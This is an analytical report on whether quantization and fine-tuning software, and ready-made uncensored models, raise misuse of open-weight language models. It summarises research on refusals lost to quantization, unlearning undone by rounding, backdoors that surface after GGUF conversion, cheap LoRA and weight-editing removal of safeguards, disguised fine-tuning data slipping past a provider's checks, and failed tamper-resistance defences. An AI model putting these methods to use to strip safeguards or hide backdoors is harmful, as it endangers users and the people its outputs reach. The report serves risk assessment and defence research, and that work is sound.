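| 4-bit | 65.7 → 64.6 | 39.1 → 36.5 |
| 3-bit | 65.6 → 62.4 | 39.4 → 35.4 |
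| 2-bit | 65.7 → 53.0 | 39.6 → 19.8 |

Egashira and colleagues had tampered with these models to make them write insecure code after conversion, which may account for some of the loss in programming. MMLU scores fell by almost the same amount in models with other kinds of tampering, so the MMLU losses probably come from the rounding.

The 2-bit version lost half its programming ability but a smaller share of its exam knowledge. That matters for misuse because hacking depends on working code, while a scam message can work despite a few clumsy sentences. Quantization may also reduce performance on long tasks more than short tests suggest. In an invented example, if a model needs 50 correct steps in a row and its success rate per step drops from 99% to 98%, its chance of finishing falls from 61% to 36%. A harness that catches mistakes would make the drop smaller. Direct measurements of quantized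 models on hacking or weapons tasks would be much better evidence than the programming or knowledge exams.

A misuser can therefore shrink a model's file to a quarter of its size by quantizing it to 4 bits, with little loss of ability. For a small model, going down to 2 bits seems to lose too much ability to justify the space saved, and a smaller model at 4 bits may be the better choice.

### Refusals

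Rounding changes the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests along with all the others. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantized versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. A second AI model judged whether each version had refused, and the largest change in refusal rate depended heavily on the method:

| Format | Largest change in refusal rate, in percentage points |
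|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 16.4 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 51.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 56.8 |

Seven of the 11 GPTQ and AWQ versions lost between 12 and 68 points on the study's direct measure of refusal, though the quality of their ordinary answers seemed to hold up. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved them. The worst was a GPTQ version of a Llama model with a billion weights.

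The quality measure is questionable, though, because it scored that Llama version more than eight points above the original, and there is no obvious reason why rounding should improve a model so much. The difference between 4-bit GGUF and 4-bit GPTQ is also hard to explain. One possible reason is that GPTQ minimises error on ordinary sample text, which might do little to preserve the responses to harmful requests, but Kadadekar looked for causes inside the models and mostly found weak signals or none.

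Other studies disagree about how much quantization weakens safeguards. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews them and calls the results inconclusive for methods that quantize a finished model. Methods that keep training the model during quantization tend to weaken safeguards more consistently. The review also cites a finding that larger models behave more alike across methods, so Kadadekar's results for very small models may overstate the danger for large ones.

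Quantization can strengthen refusals. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a way to choose quantization settings that restore safeguards a model lost in fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-weight model, this took less than 40 minutes on one gaming graphics card.

Someone who downloads an ordinary 4-bit GGUF file will probably get a model that refuses about as often as the original. Accidental damage from GPTQ or AWQ might help someone who wants to misuse a model and happens to pick a damaged version, but fine-tuning removes refusals more dependably.

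### Knowledge that comes back

A developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it. This process, called unlearning, usually involves further training that lowers the model's ability to produce certain material while preserving its other abilities. Because the change is in the weights, someone who downloads the model can't simply delete it, as they could a separate filter.

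Zhang and colleagues found that quantization can undo unlearning. They applied six versions of two unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the versions also designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After 4-bit quantization, this rose to 83%. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much knowledge as plain rounding did.

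The earlier block shows why. Suppose unlearning moves the second weight from −0.33 to −0.31. With the 4-bit scale of 0.10, both values round to −0.30, so the change is lost. With the 8-bit scale of 0.0055, they round to different integers, so the change survives.

According to *QUAIL* (2026), quantization is likely to cancel unlearning if it changes most weights by less than half a rounding step. Some small changes still alter the rounded value because the weight is near a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.001 gives about 1% of them a new integer at 4 bits and 18% at 8 bits.

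The 83% is an average for particular methods, books and articles. In a separate test on facts about famous people, one of the same basic unlearning methods lowered a model's score from 76 to 36, and quantization raised it to only 43. News and novels are also imperfect stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, which a model may pick up from thousands of scattered sources.

Later work confirms the problem and offers ways to reduce it. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that ordinary unlearning often makes changes too small to survive at 4 bits. Concentrating the changes in a LoRA adapter preserved more of them. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also held up fairly well. One of its four scores for remembered material rose by nine points at 4 bits, but stayed below the score of a model that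 had never trained on the material. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) searches for weights that can change slightly without bringing back the unlearned material, so that rounding reverses less of the unlearning.

The test most relevant to misuse is in *KUDA* (2026), which used WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The unlearned models did not consistently regain that knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit versions lost some general ability. As with the other new methods, the method's inventors ran the test themselves.

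*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) avoids rounding errors by leaving the weights unchanged and redirecting the model's internal signals while it runs. This cut one model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, users of an open model could leave out the redirection as easily as they can leave out Stable Diffusion's filter.

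Zhang and colleagues found a serious flaw in some unlearning methods, which developers can probably fix. Any developer who relies on unlearning should at least test a 4-bit copy before release, since many users will run one. Even if the unlearning survives quantization, a determined person can try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

### Harmless until someone converts it

Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit the same rounding. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, then trains it again to hide the misbehaviour, keeping most weights close enough to their earlier values that they still round to the same integers. The model looks harmless at full precision, but converting it to GGUF discards the second round of training and brings the misbehaviour back.

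In one test, a tampered version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights wrote code without detectable security flaws 99.9% of the time at full precision, but 20% of the time after 4-bit conversion. The rate for the untampered original was 71.5%. Another tampered version mentioned McDonald's in fewer than 1% of its answers before conversion and 87% afterwards. The researchers could also target nine GGUF versions at once, though the effect was usually weaker.

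Here the victim is the person who downloads the model, perhaps a programmer who copies the insecure code into a product. This risk is different from misuse by the downloader. The person who converts the model may also be innocent, since volunteers often convert models just to make them easier to run.

In an experiment closer to misuse, jailbreak attempts on four small chat models succeeded at most 15% of the time at full precision, but between 75% and 94% of the time after 4-bit conversion. Someone could use this effect to get an unsafe model past a safety check that examines only the original file. A misuser who just wants a compliant model doesn't need to hide its behaviour this way, because people already publish such models openly.

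Adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion can block the attack, but the right amount differs between models, and too much makes the model worse. A simpler precaution is to test the converted file as well as the original.

### Code or ready-made files

Most people who use a quantized model have never quantized one. Egashira and colleagues counted over 70,000 shared k-quant models on Hugging Face and more than 100 million downloads through popular programs. They say third parties commonly convert the models because k-quants take more computing than simple rounding. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) reports that most uses of llama.cpp rely on quantized files.

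Ready-made quantized files account for most of the immediate effect on ordinary users, who could still run every model already converted if the quantization code disappeared. If the files disappeared instead, those users would have to wait for somebody to convert the models again. The code makes the files quick to replace, since a skilled person can convert a small model in minutes on an ordinary computer and everyone can then use that one upload.

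Withholding the code would matter more for very small files than for moderately small ones. A programmer can write plain 8-bit rounding in a few lines. It halves the memory, and in the tests by Zhang and colleagues it lowered scores by about one point. Careful methods like k-quants are worth using at 4 bits and below, where plain rounding does more damage, but their code is already public.

Developers are also removing the need for separate quantization code. Google and Thinking Machines supply their own 4-bit versions, and Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits. Nvidia (2026) released its own 4-bit version of K3 on August 14. Anyone who downloads one of these files gets the memory saving with the weights.

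For the largest models, storage may be harder to replace than code. On its K3 page, QuantTrio asks for support because large files are expensive to host, and calls Hugging Face storage "the main bottleneck". A hosting site that refused such a file could therefore delay its spread more than a developer who kept a quantization script private, at least until another site accepted the file.

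## Fine-tuning code and the cost of removing safeguards

Quantization sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. People can also remove them deliberately by fine-tuning, which is now so cheap that computing power is barely an obstacle. Some of the saving comes from better methods, which a skilled person could program from a published description. The rest comes from ready-made code, and only that part would disappear if developers withheld their software.

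### LoRA and QLoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. In each layer, the computer multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67.1 million numbers. B has 8,192 rows and r columns, while A has r rows and 8,192 columns. The user chooses r, the rank. With r = 16, B and A together contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Their product, BA, has the same dimensions as W, so it can change every number in W, but only in restricted patterns. With r = 1, for example, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row. B starts at zero, so the model's answers don't change until training changes B.

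The main saving is in memory. For every weight that training adjusts, the computer also stores several other numbers used to calculate the next adjustment. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) cites more than 780 gigabytes for ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-weight Llama model, or 12 bytes per weight. A frozen weight stored at 16 bits needs only two bytes.

QLoRA also shrinks the frozen weights by storing W at 4 bits, while training B and A at higher precision. Dettmers (2023) used this method in *QLoRA* to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU and matched the results of 16-bit fine-tuning.

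The table gives approximate memory needs. The LoRA figures for the smaller model come from *FinLoRA* (2024), which measured them on Llama 3. The top row assumes 12 bytes per weight, and the remaining figures are estimates based on the size of the frozen weights.

| Method | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96 GB | 840 GB |
| LoRA, frozen weights at 16 bits | 31 GB | over 140 GB |
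| LoRA, frozen weights at 8 bits | 11 GB | 70 to 80 GB |
| LoRA, frozen weights at 4 bits | 8 GB | at least 35 GB |

The smaller model goes from needing two data-centre chips to fitting on an ordinary gaming card. LoRA saves much less computing time than memory, because the computer must still run every training example through the whole model.

### What the libraries add

The LoRA formula takes only a few lines of code, but a working training program also has to load the weights, put the training conversations into the model's chat format, select the parts of each conversation to learn from, fit everything into memory and save an adapter that an inference engine can read.

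TRL, a free library from Hugging Face, supplies code for most of the fine-tuning process. Unsloth, the group that made the 1-bit version of Inkling, offers faster versions of the most demanding calculations, along with example programs that beginners can run on a rented machine. With these tools, someone who couldn't write a training program can choose a model, supply some data and start training.

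Chan and colleagues may be right that the code is a small barrier for a programmer, but everyone else needs the libraries to fine-tune a model at all.

### The early experiments

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed nearly all refusals from the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. They used LoRA on a quantized copy with a single GPU and spent less than $200, including GPU rental and making the training data. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the modified model refused 0.6%. The modified model also scored one percentage point higher on each of two tests of general ability.

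However, the original safeguards were fairly weak. On another set of requests, a simple jailbreak reduced the refusal rates of the Llama 2-Chat models to between 35% and 55% without any training. The fall from 95% to 0.6% therefore overstates how much extra help fine-tuning gave someone trying to misuse the models. The experiment also counted refusals, and a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer.

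Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported similar results that year in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They removed safeguards from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat and from a closed OpenAI model. They also found that training on harmless data could accidentally weaken safeguards.

By mid-2024, the computing needed to remove a model's safeguards cost almost nothing. Volkov removed the refusals from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in five minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip, for under 50 cents. The 70-billion-weight version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Volkov also modified the smaller model in half an hour on a free Google service. The resulting adapters were under 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of the model could attach one.

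The fall from $200 to $2.50 exaggerates the progress, because the $200 budget of Lermen and colleagues included making the data, while Volkov reused data from earlier projects, including theirs. Volkov's comparison counts only GPU time: hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

### Better algorithms or packaged code

Volkov credits most of the saving to three published ideas. LoRA trains far fewer numbers, quantization shrinks the frozen weights to a quarter of their size, and FlashAttention, a way of organising calculations around a GPU's memory, makes training about eight times faster. In principle, anyone who can program these methods can benefit from them without using anyone else's code.

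In practice the distinction is unclear. A competent programmer can implement LoRA in an afternoon, but very few people can write a fast version of FlashAttention, because it requires detailed knowledge of the chip. Most users get that eightfold saving only because someone else packaged the code. Volkov also used existing libraries for training, quantization and speed.

Nobody seems to have measured how much fine-tuning libraries help. The obvious experiment would be to give two groups of equally skilled people the same weights and the same harmless task, but let only one group use the libraries. Comparing how many people in each group finished, and how long they took, would give a direct estimate of the libraries' effect.

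Shared training code could save far more in labour than the GPU bill. Suppose an engineer who charges $100 an hour needs 20 hours to write and debug a training program. The program would cost $2,000, or 800 times the $2.50 that Volkov spent on computing. Only the first person has to pay this, because everyone else can use the program for free once it is shared. A good coding model could also probably write one for a standard model in minutes now, so any single library matters less than it did in 2023.

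Some ways of removing refusals need no training code. Volkov also tested a method that finds an internal signal associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. This took even less compute than LoRA. Withholding fine-tuning code would not prevent someone from using this method.

### Safeguard removal since 2025

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, combined two kinds of safeguard removal and several tests in one package. They applied it to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 500 million to 405 billion weights.

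The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge barely changed, so the original safety training had mostly kept the models from giving out information they already contained.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's knowledge score by its compliance rate to estimate its "effective dangerous capabilities". The knowledge score was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest. If both complied with 5% of requests before their safeguards were removed and 95% afterwards, the estimate would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the small model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the large one. The same software would therefore raise the estimate more when the weights are more capable, as the opening section's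 account of complements would predict.

This measure is crude because guessing alone scores 25% on the knowledge test, and its questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning also typically lowered the models' accuracy on simple trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, which the knowledge test did not detect. Editing out the refusal signal caused no such loss.

The toolkit couldn't modify the 405-billion-weight Llama on the researchers' eight GPUs. They wrote separate code to fine-tune a quantized copy, but did not manage to apply the editing method to it. A skilled team could work around most of the problem, but a beginner who relied on the toolkit would have had to use a smaller model.

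*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, came out at the KDD conference in August 2026. It tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. For each combination of model and modification, a program tried 40 sets of training settings. It then picked the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth.

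An automatic grader rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. LoRA averaged 0.81 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.82, so LoRA removed refusals about as well despite being cheaper. In preliminary tests with LoRA, a 32-billion-weight model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-weight model 0.93.

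When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on how much ability a model could lose, one model's general test score fell from 59% to 18%, but it still seemed very harmful. Counting only refusals can therefore make a badly damaged model look dangerous. The effect of removing safeguards also depends on how strong they were to begin with. One Mistral model already scored 0.64 before any tampering, so removing its safeguards could add relatively little.

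At Volkov's 50 cents each, forty attempts per attack would cost $20. Automatic searches of this kind also replace some expertise. Seger and colleagues said in 2023 that practical experience helps when training goes wrong, and now a program can keep trying different settings until something works. Packaged software may contribute more by automating this search than by supplying the training code.

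### Withholding a method or publishing a toolkit

Lermen and colleagues kept the weights of their modified model private to prevent direct misuse. They also withheld the training data and the exact method to keep others from repeating their work.

Dombrowski and colleagues published their toolkit, arguing that developers were testing their models with the safeguards in place, even though anyone could remove them after release. They argued that a shared toolkit would let developers and outsiders measure what protection remained, and would encourage work on stronger safeguards. Their test includes questions about weapons and cyberattacks, but they published no answers to them.

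The early withholding probably delayed misuse very little. Volkov notes that someone released a good modified version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model 20 days after the original came out. Even if Lermen and colleagues' exact method had been hard to guess, misusers would not have needed it.

By 2025 the removal techniques in the toolkit were already public, so publishing it probably added little risk. But the toolkit made them easier to use, which could have helped people who couldn't combine the earlier code themselves. The benefit of publishing it depends on whether developers test their models against these techniques, and few seem to. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

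The data may have been more worth withholding than the code, since ordinary fine-tuning libraries work equally well on harmful examples. But the need for data is only a small obstacle to removing simple refusals, which researchers have done with very small datasets.

### Fine-tuning a model without its weights

Hosted fine-tuning is the most direct test of whether training access can increase misuse when the weights stay closed. If it can, then M(0,1), the misuse with tooling but without open weights, is above zero.

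In early experiments, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents, and the modified model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 in a similar way and reported a 95% success rate in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023). Neither team had the weights or needed to write training code.

A provider can inspect the training data, turn customers away, and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. Hossain and colleagues describe further defences that add safety training during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. Only someone who controls the fine-tuning can use these defences, so they can't protect a model that a misuser fine-tunes on their own computer.

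But customers can disguise harmful training data. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues got past several kinds of checks and produced a version of GPT-4 that followed harmful instructions 99% of the time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists reliably detecting disguised data as an open problem.

These experiments show that training access alone can weaken a closed model's safeguards, which answers the second question in the opening section. They don't measure how much misuse follows. Providers have probably changed their checks since 2023 and 2024, and the researchers had no reason to fear losing an account.

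The danger is also easier to contain than it is with open weights, because a provider that discovers a modified model can delete it.

### Training a model to resist

A developer could accept that fine-tuning code is widely available and try to make the weights harder to modify. If this worked, the same libraries would be less useful for misuse.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this with a method called TAR, which rehearses attacks during training. The program repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker might, measures how far the safeguard has failed, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Simplified, it looks for weights θ that minimise

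λ₁ × average harm after attack(θ) + λ₂ × loss of ordinary ability(θ)

The average covers many simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. The second term is necessary because a developer could easily make a model resistant by ruining it. For example, a model with random weights contains no dangerous knowledge to recover, but it also can't do anything useful.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The model answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly before any safeguard and 28.1% after TAR, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, by default 500 steps long. In each step, the program processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights. The average score rose to only 35.2%, while models with earlier safeguards returned to above 60%.

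TAR substantially lowered the model's score on other subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was also much less useful for protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3. TAR's resistance to LoRA and similar methods varied, which is a serious weakness because those are the methods most people can afford.

TAR did worse in outside tests. Qi and colleagues re-examined it in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this paper and another study found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues cite the same paper as showing that small changes in an attacker's settings can defeat supposedly resistant safeguards.

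Hossain and colleagues found similar results. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on their general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Under the strongest attack, its harmfulness score was only 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's. They tested seven defences, including TAR, on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

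Some defences did better against weak attacks. When only 2% of the training data was harmful and the training was short, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might help a company that accidentally includes a few bad examples in its data, but a determined attacker would use more harmful data.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that, in tests by outsiders, the best defences resisted tampering for several hundred fine-tuning steps, although developers of defences often report thousands. Attackers may not need fine-tuning at all. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that well-known jailbreaks raised attack success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

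### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, then training new models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The stricter version of the filter removed many harmless documents, taking out about 8% of the main training data's documents and 9% of those in a smaller final batch. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

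The filtered models were much harder to modify than models with safeguards added afterwards. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, so a user would be unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident.

Ten thousand steps is a small amount of computing. The filtered models had trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate from O'Brien and colleagues' figures that one such fine-tuning run takes about 10 hours on one H200 chip and costs $50. They conclude that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100.

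The amount of computing required is therefore a poor measure of this safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues point out that their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Packaged code can help with the fine-tuning but doesn't supply the dataset. An attacker needs examples of compliance to remove refusals, but a large collection of relevant text to restore missing scientific knowledge.

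A larger model would cost more to modify. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, about 15 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. If the same number of training tokens were enough and the cost rose in proportion, the $50 run would cost about $750. The attacker would also need software that can train a model across many servers, so ready-made code could help even a professional team.

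Maiwald and colleagues tested how the cost of removing safeguards changes with model size, but in models that work with proteins instead of text. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models, and restoring it took more computing. Even so, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79.

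In those experiments, the researchers already had the missing data because they had removed it themselves. The experiments therefore fairly test what fine-tuning costs, but they are little help in estimating how long an outsider would take to assemble the data. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, says that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. That justification is weak if the excluded data is easy to download, and stronger if only specialists could collect it.

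Filtering has another weakness, which fine-tuning code doesn't affect. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material, reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A harness that searches the web could provide such passages automatically, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read them directly.

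Filtering also works much better against some kinds of misuse than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that it can keep a model from learning a whole scientific field, but does not produce durable refusals. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Fraud is harder still, because a model that can write a polite email from a bank can already do most of what a scammer needs, and no developer could filter out that ability without making the model useless.

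## Ready-made modified models

People have removed the refusals from many popular open-weight models and posted the results on Hugging Face, so someone who wants such a model rarely has to modify one themselves. Anyone who downloads one of these models doesn't need fine-tuning code, training data or the skill to fine-tune a model.

### One modification, many users

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) maps the supply chain for these models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. A producer removes a model's refusals and uploads the result. A redistributor then makes and uploads quantized copies in formats such as GGUF. The user downloads a copy and opens it in an inference engine.

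10a Labs found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 quantized copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. It counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed models. The two groups don't seem to coordinate. Redistributors take whatever producers have posted publicly, and the busiest one accepts requests from users.

The modification survives quantization fairly well. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sent 55 harmful requests to 12 quantized models and to the uncensored models they came from. The quantized models answered 68% of the requests and the unquantized models 72%.

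A single modification can therefore serve everyone who wants one. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a large model that Z.ai released in August 2026, at about $1,200. If one person pays that and 10,000 people download the result for free, the cost is 12 cents per user.

Withholding fine-tuning code would protect against these users only if it stopped nearly every producer. According to 10a Labs, 22 producers made 31% of the originals. Even if every other producer had lacked the software, those 22 would have supplied more than 1,000 modified models.

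### Automated removal

Tools now automate the training-free way of removing refusals, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024.

10a Labs tracked uploads of modified models before and after one free tool of this kind came out in late 2025. Producers uploaded about 89 original modified models per month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months afterwards. In those four and a half months, the number of people who had ever produced one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

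This is unusually direct evidence of what happens when removal software gets easier to use, but the tool probably didn't cause the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026, or about 183 of the average 338 models per month. Other methods produced the remaining 155 or so, which is also well above 89. Interest was already growing, and developers kept releasing new models to modify. Still, producers made 132 models with the tool in November 2025 and about 106 by other means, so it seems to have added to the older methods' output without replacing it.

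More modified models do not necessarily mean more use. 10a Labs also counted projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend modified models. New projects rose from about 30 per month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, but growth sped up from mid-2025, before the tool existed. 10a Labs links the faster growth to improvements in Ollama's catalogue, which made modified models easy to install. Of the 1,643 projects it found, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent use one family of modified models, which Ollama's catalogue offers by default.

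The timing is only a correlation, and coding assistants also improved greatly in 2025, which probably increased the number of GitHub projects of every kind. But it makes sense that convenience would matter more than the number of models, because someone who already has a good modified version of Qwen gains very little from a hundred more.

### From 19% to 80% compliance

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". The search, which covered the period up to September 9, 2025, found 8,608 repositories, each usually containing one model. Of these repositories, 53.5% contained GGUF files.

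A search like this misses modified models with innocent names. It also picks up some that may never have had their safeguards removed, because "roleplay" was one of the search terms.

Sokhansanj then tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. An AI model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj revised them. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its verdicts on whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time on a sample of 300. The modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2%. For harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

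The 20 modified models were not a random sample, because the selection favoured large, recent models from each major family. The smallest had 14 billion weights, while the most common size on Hugging Face was about 8 billion. The five unmodified models didn't include the original of every modified one, so the gap between 19.2% and 80.0% is not a before-and-after comparison. One of the five complied with 39% of the requests, which raised the average because the group was so small.

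Lin and colleagues did compare modified models with their own originals and found a similar difference. Models modified by editing the weights answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for the originals. Fine-tuned models answered 78%, compared with 21% for their originals. The measure was cruder because it counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as an answer.

A model can comply without giving a useful answer, and Sokhansanj also counted partial answers as compliance. Some requests tested Chinese speech rules, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which most readers outside China would not consider dangerous.

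Nearly all the requests were also plain questions, so the gap does not account for what a jailbreak could have got out of the unmodified models. Compliance did not depend on model size in Sokhansanj's test, but the danger probably does, as it does in the estimates by Dombrowski and colleagues.

### Links to crime

Lin and colleagues found modified models by tracing how models were related. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, using data up to July 1, 2025, and mapped which other models and datasets each one came from. They first used descriptions to label 2,436 models, half of them uncensored, and 171 datasets. A neural network then labelled the rest using their descriptions and the models and datasets they were linked to. For example, if somebody had fine-tuned an uncensored model on a toxic dataset, the network could label the result uncensored even if nobody had described it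 that way.

The network flagged 11,598 models, about three quarters of them compressed copies. It classified about 99% of the models with known labels correctly, compared with 74% for a keyword search. This gap is another reason to treat Sokhansanj's count as approximate.

However, Lin and colleagues call any model without proper safeguards "uncensored", including official models that never had any. Seven of the ten most downloaded are original releases from the French company Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI. Those seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the study, so its download figures are a poor measure of how popular modified models are.

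The researchers looked for links to crime in web services, GitHub projects and underground forums. They could identify the models behind 65 web services that seemed to offer uncensored AI, and 52 of these used at least one uncensored open model. Of those 52 services, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. On GitHub, they found 229 projects that used uncensored models and classified 14 as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and the other 12 shared advice on building one.

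The study provides fairly weak evidence of cybercrime. Most of the services it classifies as malicious offer sexual role-play, which may be legal when it involves only adults, although users of one service had created scenarios about children. The evidence on hacking consists of ten websites and some of the forum listings, and none of it shows that anyone attacked a victim. The role of the modified models is also uncertain, because 71% of the 52 web services also offered closed models or models with safeguards.

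10a Labs classified 411 of 1,643 GitHub projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, compared with 6% for Lin and colleagues, and called the rest ambiguous. Its definition was broader and covered hacking, fraud, malware and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Both studies counted published software, which may have had many criminal users or none.

### GLM-5.3 within a week

By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). This is lower than the earlier totals, but each count covers different things, so the number of such models didn't necessarily fall.

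| Source | Data up to | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Compressed copies and official models without safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that matched a keyword search |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, quantized copies, merged models and 178 datasets |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with certain tags |

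The number of originals, 3,471 in 10a Labs' data, is the best guide to how often people removed safeguards. The larger totals better indicate how easily a user can find a modified model that runs on a particular machine.

A modified version can follow a release within days, as happened with GLM-5.3. Z.ai published the weights on August 25 according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, or on August 28 according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On August 31, a start-up called Abliteration launched a version with the refusals removed, as reported in 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The first modified version therefore took at most six days, and somebody may have made one privately sooner. In 2024, a good modified version of the largest Llama 3 model took 20 days.

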